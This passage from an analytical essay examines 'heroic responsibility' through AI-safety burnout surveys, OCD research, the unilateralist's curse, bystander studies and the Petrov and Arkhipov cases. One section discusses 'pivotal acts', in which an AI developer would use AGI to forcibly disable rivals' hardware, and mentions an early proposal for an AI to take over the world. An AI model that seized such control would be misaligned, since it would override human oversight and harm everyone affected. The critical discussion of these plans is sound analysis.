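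A commenter had told Dixon-Luinenburg much the same ten years earlier. The commenter often did logistical chores that others could have argued were a waste of the commenter's talents, because otherwise something important wouldn't get done. They thought this was what Yudkowsky had meant by heroic responsibility, and that Dixon-Luinenburg was the best example of it they had met.

If they were right, a sidekick who makes sure the room is booked may be practising heroic responsibility better than a founder who is too busy with the larger mission to check. But another commenter on the explainer warned that business owners often don't notice when an employee has rescued a process, and that some resent it because they wanted to control the process themselves.

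### What it does to the person

The commenter whose friend threatened suicide found that staying in the friendship didn't help her either. He didn't know whether he would have left sooner if he had never heard of heroic responsibility, but it wouldn't have surprised him. Someone in the 2015 discussion was still stuck, and described "crushing myself with the weight of heroic responsibility", which made them much less effective. They had concluded that they weren't capable of being a hero, yet they felt despair whenever they considered being anything else.

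Two people with a history of anxiety drew opposite conclusions about the speech in the 2014 debate. One said that people with anxiety disorders already struggle not to blame themselves for events outside their control, so "it's always your fault" is useless to them as guidance. The other said that Hermione's approach would have driven them insane, because they kept trusting institutions to deal with problems and being disappointed. They felt better once they relied on their own judgement, but they had also learned that taking on too much is as irresponsible as complete negligence.

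Taken literally, heroic responsibility would torment anyone. A LessWrong commenter who had very bad experiences with the idea argued that someone responsible for everything bad that happens is responsible for more evil than Hitler, and may end up comparing themselves to Satan. Another replied that you can clean up a mess without believing you caused it. For instance, when heavy rain threatened their team's property in Berkeley, somebody stepped forward and dealt with it.

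The distinction is sound, but rain stops, and work on AI risk may last a person's whole working life. A reader of the sidekicks post contrasted this with the quest in *The Lord of the Rings*, which takes about six months. People who devote themselves to AI risk can't look forward to the day when they have finished.

Clinical psychologists have studied a similar belief. In 1985 the British psychologist Paul Salkovskis proposed that *inflated responsibility* helps to explain obsessive-compulsive disorder. Most people sometimes have an unwanted thought about harm, such as a fire at home. In his account, people with the disorder take the thought to mean that they will be to blame if the harm happens, so they check the stove. Checking brings relief, which teaches them to check again. He and his colleagues later developed a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree that failing to prevent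 a disaster is as bad as causing one, a 'view Harry would share completely.

Experiments support part of this account. In 1995 Cynthia Lopatka and Stanley Rachman changed how responsible people with the disorder felt for possible harm. When participants felt less responsible, they felt less discomfort and less urge to check. In the same year Robert Ladouceur and colleagues asked volunteers without the disorder to sort pills. Those who believed other people's safety depended on the results hesitated and checked more.

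Extra checking is good if the pills are real medicine and the sorter stops after one careful look. It becomes an illness when no amount is enough, and Harry's rule sets no limit. But the comparison is imperfect, because the studies don't show that a moral idea can cause the disorder, and patients usually fear harms that are very unlikely. A therapist can help a patient stop checking the stove, but can't tell an AI researcher that the danger they work on isn't real.

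A common treatment exercise applies more directly. The therapist asks the patient to list everyone and everything that would contribute to the feared outcome, and to give each a slice of a pie chart. The patient adds their own slice last, and it is usually small. Like the Shapley value, the exercise divides responsibility among everyone involved.

### What the surveys can show

In 2026, *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* publicised survey figures that the mathematician and entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg had discussed on a podcast. The typical respondent working on AI safety reported six psychological problems. Burnout affected 59% and guilt 56%. About half (52%) said their difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most kept working but struggled to rest, stay motivated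 and separate work from their personal lives.

It is tempting to conclude that people are buckling under the weight of the world. A commenter called that explanation partly true but flattering, and suspected ordinary causes such as long hours and competition for status. The commenter asked GPT for comparable figures on academics, mostly early in their careers:

| Problem | AI safety workers | Academics |
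|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% often had such thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% had symptoms of a disorder in one study; 17% had clinically significant symptoms in another |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% had symptoms of a disorder in one study; 24% had clinically significant symptoms in another |
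| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Considered leaving | 45%, including cutting back | 51%, because of work-related mental health |

The questions differ too much to tell which group is worse off, but the academics' figures are bad enough to show that a job can wear people out even when extinction isn't at stake.

Another commenter replied that AI safety is comparatively well funded, so similar rates of distress suggest that its subject matter does extra harm. But many people in the field lack secure jobs. Organisers of its training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. That is a large number for such a small field. A 2025 estimate counted about 1,100 full-time workers, though it covered only self-described AI safety organisations and probably missed a few thousand people.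 Among 647 people who had completed at least one of nine training programmes, about a fifth had done more than one. Someone who must apply for a new position every few months has reason to feel anxious, whatever they believe about responsibility.

The surveys of effective altruists are no more conclusive. Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas surveyed about 187 people for *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results*. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life at 6.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the European Union in 2018, and worked nearly 15 hours a week less than they had planned. But 58% called their mental health good or better. The organisers had advertised the survey heavily among people interested in mental health, and warned that the results can't be used to estimate how common any problem is in the movement.

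*2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* has a similar limitation, because its organisers wanted to learn about people who were struggling rather than count them. Depression and anxiety were the most common problems among its 352 responses. An earlier survey of 303 effective altruists is more informative because it compared people by their involvement in the movement. More involved respondents had slightly better mental health, though the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents had lost 1,758 hours of work to mental illness in the previous two weeks, an average of about three hours a week per person.

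A fair test would also need to compare people in the movement with similar people outside it. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* reported that nobody seemed to have done this. It also suggested that conscientious people who brood about the world's problems might have done so anyway, perhaps about climate change or refugees.

None of these surveys compares people who practise heroic responsibility with people who don't, and nobody in the debate has produced a study that does. To test Dixon-Luinenburg's prediction, researchers could teach the idea to the staff of randomly chosen wards and subsidiarity to the staff of others, then count the errors, quarrels and resignations a year later. Until somebody does this, her 99% remains a guess, and the best evidence of harm is a small number of personal accounts, which show that the idea can hurt people badly but not how often it does.

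### Remedies

Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, argues in his mid-2010s blog series "Replacing Guilt" that guilt is a poor way to motivate yourself. He says that a person who keeps failing in the same way should study the pattern and try something different, because more self-punishment is unlikely to work any better. He points out that people feel guilty for failing to work until they drop every day, even though that is impossible, and that nobody feels guilty for failing to do other impossible things, such as curing Alzheimer's disease by snapping their fingers.

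Soares also advises against letting your mood follow the state of the world. The world will probably contain terrible suffering for as long as you live, so a person who matches their mood to it will always be grim, which won't help anyone. He tells readers to find a pace they can sustain, and denies that working yourself ragged is a virtue. But he still agrees with Harry's speech that people should stop making excuses and aim at the result, and drops only the idea that failing makes you bad.

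The speaker at the 2025 retreat gave organisers a practical reason to enjoy the work: students won't want to join a group whose leaders are stressed and wracked with guilt. The speaker compared life to an enormous cake, saying that someone who needs only a small slice can gladly share the rest without feeling that anyone is taking it from them. The advice is appealing, but it suits people who already feel they have enough, and it rests mainly on the speaker's own experience of meditation.

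Skyler Crossman, who gave the midwinter speech about whether somebody has to act, had noticed how much burnout there was in the rationalist community. In *Does Somebody Have To, and Will Somebody Else*, Crossman therefore also asks whether somebody else will act. One example is a recent trial in which volunteers let researchers infect them with dysentery. They were brave, but others would have volunteered if they had refused, and doctors watched over them throughout. Crossman doesn't want anyone to give up heroic responsibility, only to check that nobody else will act before they take it on.

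Other proposals concern therapy and working habits. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* suggests a list of therapists who understand AI safety work, and less admiration for people who never stop working. Rethink Wellbeing, a charity that runs peer-support groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, says its programme may give participants four to eight more productive hours a week, though it bases this estimate on its own earlier groups. A shortage of therapists may not be the main obstacle, since a coach who had worked with effective altruists for nearly five years had received only about a dozen enquiries from them outside conferences.

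Soares and the retreat speaker try to change how people feel about the burden, but someone who feels better about it can still work 70 hours a week and get in their colleagues' way. Another commenter described a way to share the burden. In this person's industry, where mistakes could also kill people, those responsible for the same safety problem at different companies met regularly to work through it together. The meetings weren't intended as emotional support, but the commenter later realised how much it had helped to stop carrying the problem alone.

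## The objection that it licenses error and the pursuit of power

Someone who feels responsible for the future of humanity but is wrong about how to save it can harm millions of people who never agreed to the attempt, whereas a nurse who takes on too much mostly harms herself and her ward. In 2025 Wei Dai argued on LessWrong that this danger is a reason to stop spreading the idea of heroic responsibility.

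### Dai's argument

Dai began with another user's observation that if many people take heroic responsibility for whatever they value, a few with destructive values could ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. For example, one person with a spanner can wreck a lift that took a factory to build.

Dai then added a much larger group, people with decent values but biased beliefs. Dai was using Yudkowsky's old point about corrupted hardware against him. Dai allowed that heroic responsibility might make sense if overcoming bias were easy, but thought it is hard and few people try.

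Dai wanted to protect the boards, courts and consent rules that restrain people who are wrong, and objected to heroic responsibility because it gives each person a reason to override them. Dai compared spreading the idea to developing an AI that people will predictably misuse, even if the AI is nominally aligned.

This argument is about spreading the idea, so a particular person might still do a lot of good by holding it. It is also weaker against spreading the idea than against the attitude itself, because Dai blamed the AI race on heroic responsibility "or something equivalent" that did not come from Yudkowsky's writing. If executives arrived at the attitude by themselves, they will keep it whether or not LessWrong drops the phrase. One commenter added that founders normally fight boards that try to remove them, so ordinary self-confidence is enough to explain why Altman fought his.

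### Villains have it too

*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a LessWrong post from the same year, makes the simpler objection that people can take heroic responsibility for bad goals as well as good ones. A James Bond villain who builds a volcano lair also pursues an audacious goal despite society's disapproval, without waiting for permission to be a hero. Martin Luther King, who could have decided that he was only one minister in one church, and Osama bin Laden, who could have left the leadership of a global jihad to somebody else, both took responsibility for their goals. The post advises people to ask whether a goal is right before they cheer on the person pursuing it.

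The definition supports this objection, because it makes a person answerable for an outcome without specifying which outcome. One commenter replied that trying hard to do right is still a sign of moral strength, whatever the result, though people are also to blame if they don't check that they are right. That is a reasonable way to judge character, but it doesn't protect people from a sincere fanatic who has decided to kill them.

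If destroying is easier than helping, calling heroic responsibility "neutral" may be too generous. The post's other example is housing, where some campaigners will do whatever it takes to get homes built and some neighbours will do the same to stop them. Because a builder may need a dozen approvals and a neighbour needs only one refusal to block the project, equal determination on both sides produces fewer homes.

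But another commenter under the post wrote that criminals already have to take the initiative, because nobody else will steal for them, whereas most people think something should be done and wait for someone else to do it. If so, teaching heroic responsibility mainly changes the behaviour of decent people. This is a good answer to the fear of villains, but it doesn't address Dai's larger group, the decent people who are wrong.

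### The unilateralist's curse

Decent people can cause harm this way even if none of them is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a team of vaccine researchers who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help others build defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

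Economists know a similar problem from auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the person who goes ahead with a risky act is likely to be the one who overestimated its value the most.

In the model, each of *N* people can carry out an act alone. Each person's estimate of the act's value is its true value plus a random error, and they act if the estimate is above zero. If the act is harmful and each person has a chance *p* of misjudging it as good, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

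Suppose there are 20 people and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful act good. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that somebody acts is about 64%. A majority vote would almost never make the same mistake:

| People able to act | Chance that someone acts | Chance that a majority favours acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |
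| 20 | 64% | less than 1 in a billion |

Everyone in this example wants what is best for all, and each is right 95% of the time. Harm occurs because the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. Heroic responsibility makes this worse if it removes thoughts that would have held that person back, such as "it's not my job" or "the committee said no". If it raised each person's chance of wrongly acting from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of them would do so would rise from 64% to 88%.

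The curse also applies when any one person can block something good. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays dead.

Bostrom and colleagues give real cases too. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting. He reportedly said a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that uranium might make a bomb and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided the Germans were probably working on one and told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

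### Ways to lift it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. People who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

The obvious remedy is for the people involved to share what they know before anyone acts. But they may not know who the others are, and in a case like the virus, they may disagree about whether to share the information at all.

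They can also correct their own estimates, as a sensible bidder does by offering less than the item seems to be worth. Suppose an act is as likely to be good as bad, and everyone independently judges such acts correctly 95% of the time. Someone who thinks it is good can be 95% sure. If one equally reliable person disagrees, the two opinions cancel out and the chance falls to 50%. If two disagree, it falls to 5%. A person can sometimes make this correction without speaking to anyone, because when others could have acted and haven't, that is some evidence of what they think. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that people often overlook this and treat the curse as a problem for anyone who acts alone, however they reason.

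Finally, people can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They can follow an existing law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would work fairly well, since that person is no more likely than anyone else to be the most optimistic. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar the next year produced safety guidelines.

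Asilomar also shows that the principle of conformity leaves room for heroic responsibility. Somebody had to propose the pause and persuade the others. A person who feels responsible for the outcome can work to get the group to decide well.

Choosing who votes is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it, so a vote among those who can act would favour going ahead. For example, a vote among the companies building advanced AI would leave out everyone who decided not to start such a company.

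### When the curse does not apply

Whether someone should act alone depends largely on why the others haven't acted. Suppose 20 engineers know about a suspected fault in the lift brake and none has told the regulator. If the other 19 have tested the brake and found it safe, the one who wants to report it should doubt her own tests. If each assumes that a colleague has already reported it, or fears losing their job, their silence isn't evidence about the brake. The curse is a reason to hold back in the first case, and the bystander effect is a reason to act in the second. She has to ask the others to find out which case she is in.

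Other people's inaction is also weaker evidence against acting when their goals differ from those of the person deciding. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them. But as one LessWrong commenter noted, many of those colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed, so they were poor judges of the public interest.

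It also matters whether people's errors are independent. If all 20 people rely on the same report, they will all be wrong whenever it is. The chance that someone acts mistakenly is then only 5%, but a vote offers no protection. The curse is milder when people can undo the act, though they may waste a lot of effort doing so. It largely disappears when the act needs a majority's agreement, because no single optimist or pessimist can decide for everyone. A treaty that every country must ratify still faces the reverse form of the curse, since one mistaken refusal can block it. If the act is good, having more people who could do it is an advantage, because a few timid ones can't prevent it.

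*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that acting alone has usually helped. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. Punishment, loyalty and the habit of agreeing with neighbours already discourage people from acting alone, so a general principle of conformity would mostly slow progress. The post argues that people already understand the dangers in areas that need special caution, such as weapons technology.

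Bostrom and colleagues accept that mavericks may have done more good than harm overall, and suggest that the unilateralist's curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. But they add that people may remember the successes better. Both points are plausible, and neither side has counted the cases. A commenter on the post thought that acting alone might be good "until it suddenly isn't", because some new technologies could cause a disaster with no recovery. That worry is right for civilisation-scale risks, because a record of errors that people survived, such as the release of rabbits in Australia, can't show how much risk to take with an error they wouldn't survive.

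### Planning a pivotal act

Some people who worry about AI have discussed very large unilateral acts, which they call *pivotal acts*. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Yudkowsky defined the term in 2015 as an act that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". But in debates about AI, it usually means a single decisive act by a small group to make the world safe. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI systems run on.

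The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, criticised people who wanted an AI company to plan a pivotal act. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, might cause human extinction. Even if the first team to build AGI made it safe, they said, another team would later build an unsafe version, so the first team should use its AGI to shut down everyone else's projects, by force if necessary. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously argued this.

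He agreed about the danger and about the later teams, but denied that the first team must do the job itself. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

Critch also thought that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company preparing to sabotage its rivals has to hire people who are comfortable with sabotage. Other organisations will stop trusting it, and its staff will suspect one another. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagined a chief executive wondering whether one of these employees might leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company to serve their own idea of the greater good. Rivals who hear about the plan will race harder and take more risks. If the company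 gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop it.

The unilateralist's curse adds to the risk of error. Before acting, a team must judge that its AI is safe enough to use. If each of five teams had an independent 5% chance of wrongly trusting a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%.

Critch didn't object to the aim. He thought humanity should have some emergency way to disable a runaway AI's hardware, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to build it. He proposed instead that many states and companies install parts of a worldwide defence, including devices that could knock out computers with an electromagnetic pulse.

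Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Critch's follow-up that Critch's proposal was no less frightening once somebody filled in the details. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are. Another commenter wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan" and thought that supporters of pivotal acts were simply more pessimistic than Critch about persuading governments.

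In a longer reply, a commenter objected to treating the whole idea as shameful, because if a pivotal act turns out to be necessary, people who never dared to discuss one will rush it and do it badly. The commenter also distinguished the harm a project might cause from the harm of nobody acting. American regulators who blocked COVID tests early in the pandemic reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

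These replies weaken Critch's claim that a peaceful route is available, since he gave little evidence that governments would listen. They don't answer his point about fear, because rivals will race against a company that plans to destroy their computers even if governments can't be persuaded. The replies also support discussing pivotal acts openly more than a company secretly preparing one. Yudkowsky's 2026 proposal, a treaty whose members would destroy unmonitored datacentres, is closer to Critch's shared process than to one team burning every chip, and Yudkowsky states openly when violence would be used.

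### From responsibility to control

Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) argues in *Against responsibility* that people try to control what they are responsible for, so someone who feels responsible for everything will seek the power to control everything. He imagines Alice, who gives to a charity for rare diseases in cute puppies, and Bob, who gives to one that fights malaria. Anyone who wants to do the most good would rather Bob had the money. If Bob has already given up his right to spend his own money as he likes, he has no principled reason to respect Alice's right to spend hers.

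The resulting plan is to gain control of everything and then use it for everyone's benefit. But people with different goals can also try to gain control, and they will all get in one another's way. Hoffman expects that none of them will get as far as using it for everyone's benefit, so their effect on the world will depend on how they fought for control. Good people can't solve this by recognising one another, since "anyone can say they're acquiring power for the greater good".

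He also noticed that some people find total responsibility paralysing and look for a confident person to tell them what to do. A LessWrong user similarly described spending years helping to recruit for a secret research programme without knowing the most basic facts about it, because they trusted someone who trusted Yudkowsky. They had been "ready and willing to buy into a heroic narrative".

Hoffman's first step holds only for very large responsibilities. The lift engineer wants a working brake and has no reason to take over the company once she gets one. A person who feels responsible for the future of the universe has no such stopping point, because there is always something else to control. His argument is therefore much stronger against heroic responsibility for civilisation-scale risks than against heroic responsibility in an ordinary job.

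### The charge of self-importance

Other critics find the attitude vain. The pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1, in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, called the novel a "nerd power fantasy" and gave it one and a half stars out of five. In this view, Yudkowsky makes the wizarding world stupid so that Harry can be right about it. For example, on his first visit to the wizards' bank, Harry works out that he could make a fortune by trading gold and silver back and forth with the non-magical world, which apparently no wizard has thought of. The reviewer adds that Harry treats most people like background characters in a game and that his mistakes never have lasting consequences.

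The worry is that readers will see themselves as Harry, the one sane person in a story written to prove him right. A LessWrong commenter described the hero as someone who rushes into the cockpit to land a plane in a storm "without once asking if there's a certified pilot on board".

This is only partly fair as a reading of the novel. Yudkowsky gives Harry a final plan that would have destroyed the world if a magical vow hadn't stopped him, which su3su2u1 also mentions. But a reader can absorb a hundred chapters of Harry outsmarting adults and take little notice of the vow.

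Whether would-be heroes are vain or humble also doesn't determine whether their actions do harm, so neither critics nor defenders can settle the objection by arguing about character. Semmelweis accused doctors who ignored him of murder, and he was right about washing hands. Austin did harm although he only wanted a bit of hunting. The 20 people in the example of the curse could all be modest, and there would still be a 64% chance that at least one of them would do harm.

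Vanity matters when it distorts a person's estimates. In the comments on *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, the 2025 talk to student organisers, a critic warned that people persuade themselves a long shot is worthwhile if it has "even a 1% chance of working" when the real chance is more like 0.0001%, which is 10,000 times smaller. Someone who believes they are the only sane person around will also dismiss disagreement, which is the evidence they need to escape the curse.

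Their record of predictions is a better test than their manner. In 2022 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum reviewed Yudkowsky's record and found a habit of dramatic, overconfident forecasts, such as his belief as a young man that nanotechnology would probably soon kill everyone. The critic acknowledged choosing the examples that came to mind. Another researcher replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people should take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously without copying his exact probabilities. But someone deciding whether to act on his forecasts needs the probabilities as well as the ideas.

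### Can people take responsibility without seeking power?

The fullest reply to Dai came from a commenter who thought most powerful people, including the heads of some AI companies, want power first and responsibility second. The commenter believed the two motives look different over time. People who want to solve a problem turn down money and prestige that don't interest them, give up power for ethical reasons, and keep working long after most others would have quit. People who want power switch to whatever cause is fashionable, game the systems that give out credit, and work with whoever is in charge, however corrupt.

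These signs would help an employer or a donor to avoid opportunists, though they take years to appear. They don't help much in identifying sincere people who are wrong. Bin Laden came from a very rich family, gave up a comfortable life and stuck to his cause for decades, so he would show most of them.

Dai asked whether power corrupts most people whatever their intentions. The commenter doubted it and named three influential people as counterexamples: Francis Bacon, James Watt and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Bacon is a poor example, since he lost his post as Lord Chancellor in 1621 after confessing to corruption.

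The other two better fit the commenter's next point, that narrow powers corrupt less than general ones. A billionaire can buy almost anything, so many people will try to influence or deceive them, and the pressure distorts their thinking. An engineer in charge of a missile-defence system can do only a few specific things. Watt spent his early years working on steam engines with little money, and changed the world more than most politicians of his time. A person who wants to take responsibility for a problem can therefore look for the narrowest role that would let them solve it.

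This is good advice and the best answer to Dai's fear of corruption. But someone who is mistaken can still do enormous damage with a narrow power, as with the researcher who reveals the virus. Narrow powers can also grow. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had originally proposed building an AI to take over the world and make it safe. The commenter answered that AGI didn't look like an obvious route to power or riches at the time. It does now, and the commenter accepted that the founders of AI companies can't simply shut them down, because someone else will take over if they leave.

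A different commenter argued that bad people won't listen to Dai's warning, so good people gain nothing by listening to it. Rationality is also useful to villains, and nobody thinks good people should give it up. Dai replied that the warning was meant for everyone else, to stop them from damaging the safeguards that restrain bad people.

The commenter still had a point about careful people. Suppose that 10 of the 20 are careful, with a 1% chance each of wrongly acting, and the other 10 are careless, with a 9% chance each. The chance that at least one of them wrongly acts is about 65%. If only the careful ones heed the warning and never act alone, that chance falls to 61%, and the world loses whatever good they would have done. A warning against heroic responsibility helps only if careless people heed it. A court or a board, however, can restrain people who ignore warnings.

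The remaining reply is that boards and courts may be too weak to matter where AI is concerned. How much this damages Dai's argument depends on how weak they are. In the original example, safeguards that stopped half of all wrong acts would cut the chance of harm from 64% to about 40%, and people would be foolish to undermine them. Safeguards that stopped one in ten would cut it only to 60%. Neither Dai nor the people who replied estimated which case is closer to the truth.

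## Whether one person can change a civilisation-scale risk

Much of the disagreement about heroic responsibility is factual. Someone who takes responsibility for a civilisation-scale risk assumes that the work won't get done without them and that their effort can affect the result. If either assumption is false, they have accepted a heavy burden for nothing.

### Whether somebody else will help

Psychologists have studied the first assumption through the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to help when others are present. Their interest began with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 witnesses did nothing, an account that later researchers have questioned.

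Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a room to discuss college life with others over an intercom. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to choke and beg for help. Every voice except the student's own was a recording, and the intercom carried only one voice at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing.

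Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. These percentages are the chance that any one listener acts, though people often quote the 31% as the victim's chance of getting help. The formula behind the unilateralist's curse puts the chance that at least one listener acts at 86% for two listeners and 84% for five, about the same as for one. But help would have come later with five listeners. After 45 seconds, the chance that anyone had acted was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

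The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands and asked whether he was all right. Darley and Latané gave the students personality tests, including one for social responsibility, and the scores didn't predict who acted sooner. That result is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes to change behaviour by teaching people to feel responsible, although a study of about 65 students could easily miss a modest effect.

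In another experiment by the same psychologists, described in Yudkowsky's *Bystander Apathy* (2009), smoke came under the door of a waiting room. People alone reported it 75% of the time, but when three people sat together, at least one person reported it only 38% of the time. If each of the three had acted as people did alone, the figure would have been 98%. These people could see one another, and the usual explanation is that each took the others' calm faces as a sign that nothing was wrong. The essay adds that telling people about the bystander effect seems to reduce it, which is more encouraging for defenders of heroic responsibility.

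*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations. In an earlier experiment reported in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

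Evidence from street fights supports the same conclusion. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched security footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander tried to help in 90.9% of them, and help was more likely when more people were present. The researchers counted even a calming gesture as help, but they missed anything people shouted because the footage had no sound.

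The claim that nobody will act unless you do is usually false in an emergency. On average, 16 people watched each conflict and fewer than four stepped in, but those few were enough to get the victims help.

### Why a slow risk is different

Suppose 16 people each have an independent 23% chance of acting, which is roughly the rate in the footage. The chance that at least one acts is about 98%. If the problem needs ten people, the chance that enough of them act is less than 0.1%. Reducing a civilisation-scale risk takes many people years, and most of the work requires skills that a passer-by doesn't have. Some people will probably work on such a risk whatever any one person decides, but there may still be far too few of them.

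People may also fail to recognise a slow risk as an emergency. Darley and Latané later described helping as a series of steps: a person must notice the event, see it as an emergency, feel responsible, know what to do and decide to do it. Frantz and Mayer (2009), in *The Emergency of Climate Change*, applied these steps to global warming and found obstacles throughout, because the problem is ambiguous and hard to notice, and people doubt that anything they do will work. Heroic responsibility mainly addresses the third step, feeling responsible. It may not help someone who has never noticed the problem or can't think of anything useful to do.

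A large problem can also make people more willing to leave it to others. *Large scale problems, cognitive biases, and existential risk*, a LessWrong post, describes research in which people who saw a problem as larger and more complex were more eager to avoid learning about it and trusted the government more to handle it. In the case of the violent man, by contrast, greater danger nearly removed the bystander effect.

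Getting people to act is also not enough. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* points out that high rates of intervention don't show what makes an intervention succeed. The bystanders in Minneapolis pleaded with the police officer and filmed him, but Floyd still died.

### Petrov and Arkhipov

The two people whom writers most often credit with preventing a nuclear war were both Soviet officers on duty.

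In September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a centre that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. The computer reported an attack. Petrov judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm.

Petrov's job gave him the information and a line to his superiors, but not the power to launch anything. He seems to have made the judgement by himself, and thirty years later he still believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported a real attack, according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington. This was his opinion, and those officers never faced the same situation.

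Historians know even less about what would have happened next. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear weapons, argues on his website Russian Nuclear Forces (2022) that Petrov made a brave and correct call but probably didn't avert a war. At least three more layers of command would have assessed the alarm. Soviet plans also called for waiting to retaliate until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, so the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, believed that leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov*).

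Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on this dispute. Suppose there was an 80% chance that another officer would have confirmed the attack, and each of the three higher layers had a 30% chance of missing the error. If the leaders had a 50% chance of launching, Petrov lowered the risk of war by about 1 percentage point. If they had a 1% chance, he lowered it by about 0.022 percentage points. With a billion lives at stake, even the smaller reduction would save more than 200,000 lives on average. On Podvig's account, the reduction could be close to zero.

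Vasily Arkhipov's case is more dramatic, but the evidence is worse. He was chief of staff of a brigade of four submarines, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, that the Soviet Union sent towards Cuba in October 1962. On 27 October, American ships and planes forced his submarine, B-59, to surface. In the popular version, the captain needed the consent of all three senior officers to fire, and only Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* retells this version but notes that the details are controversial.

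The National Security Archive (2022) published a different account by Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. In it, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, came up on deck to find planes firing past him and searchlights blinding him. He thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling, called him back and calmed him down. If that is right, the signalling officer also deserves some of the credit, because he delayed Savitsky.

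Ketov wasn't aboard. Other officers aboard B-59 also say Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared, but Peace News reports that they place the order before the submarine surfaced, and none of them saw the exchange on deck. Vadim Orlov, the best known of them, later gave a milder account in which Savitsky lost his temper and then calmed down. Arkhipov described the events publicly only once, in 1997. He said a captain in that position could have dived and used his weapons, but he didn't mention doing anything to prevent it. According to *Vasily Arkhipov*, another encyclopedia article, the historian Sergey Radchenko has pointed out that the case for Arkhipov's role depends on oral testimony.

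Two other submarines in the brigade also had to surface among American forces, and neither fired, even without Arkhipov aboard. This suggests firing was never very likely, but it doesn't settle what Savitsky would have done without him.

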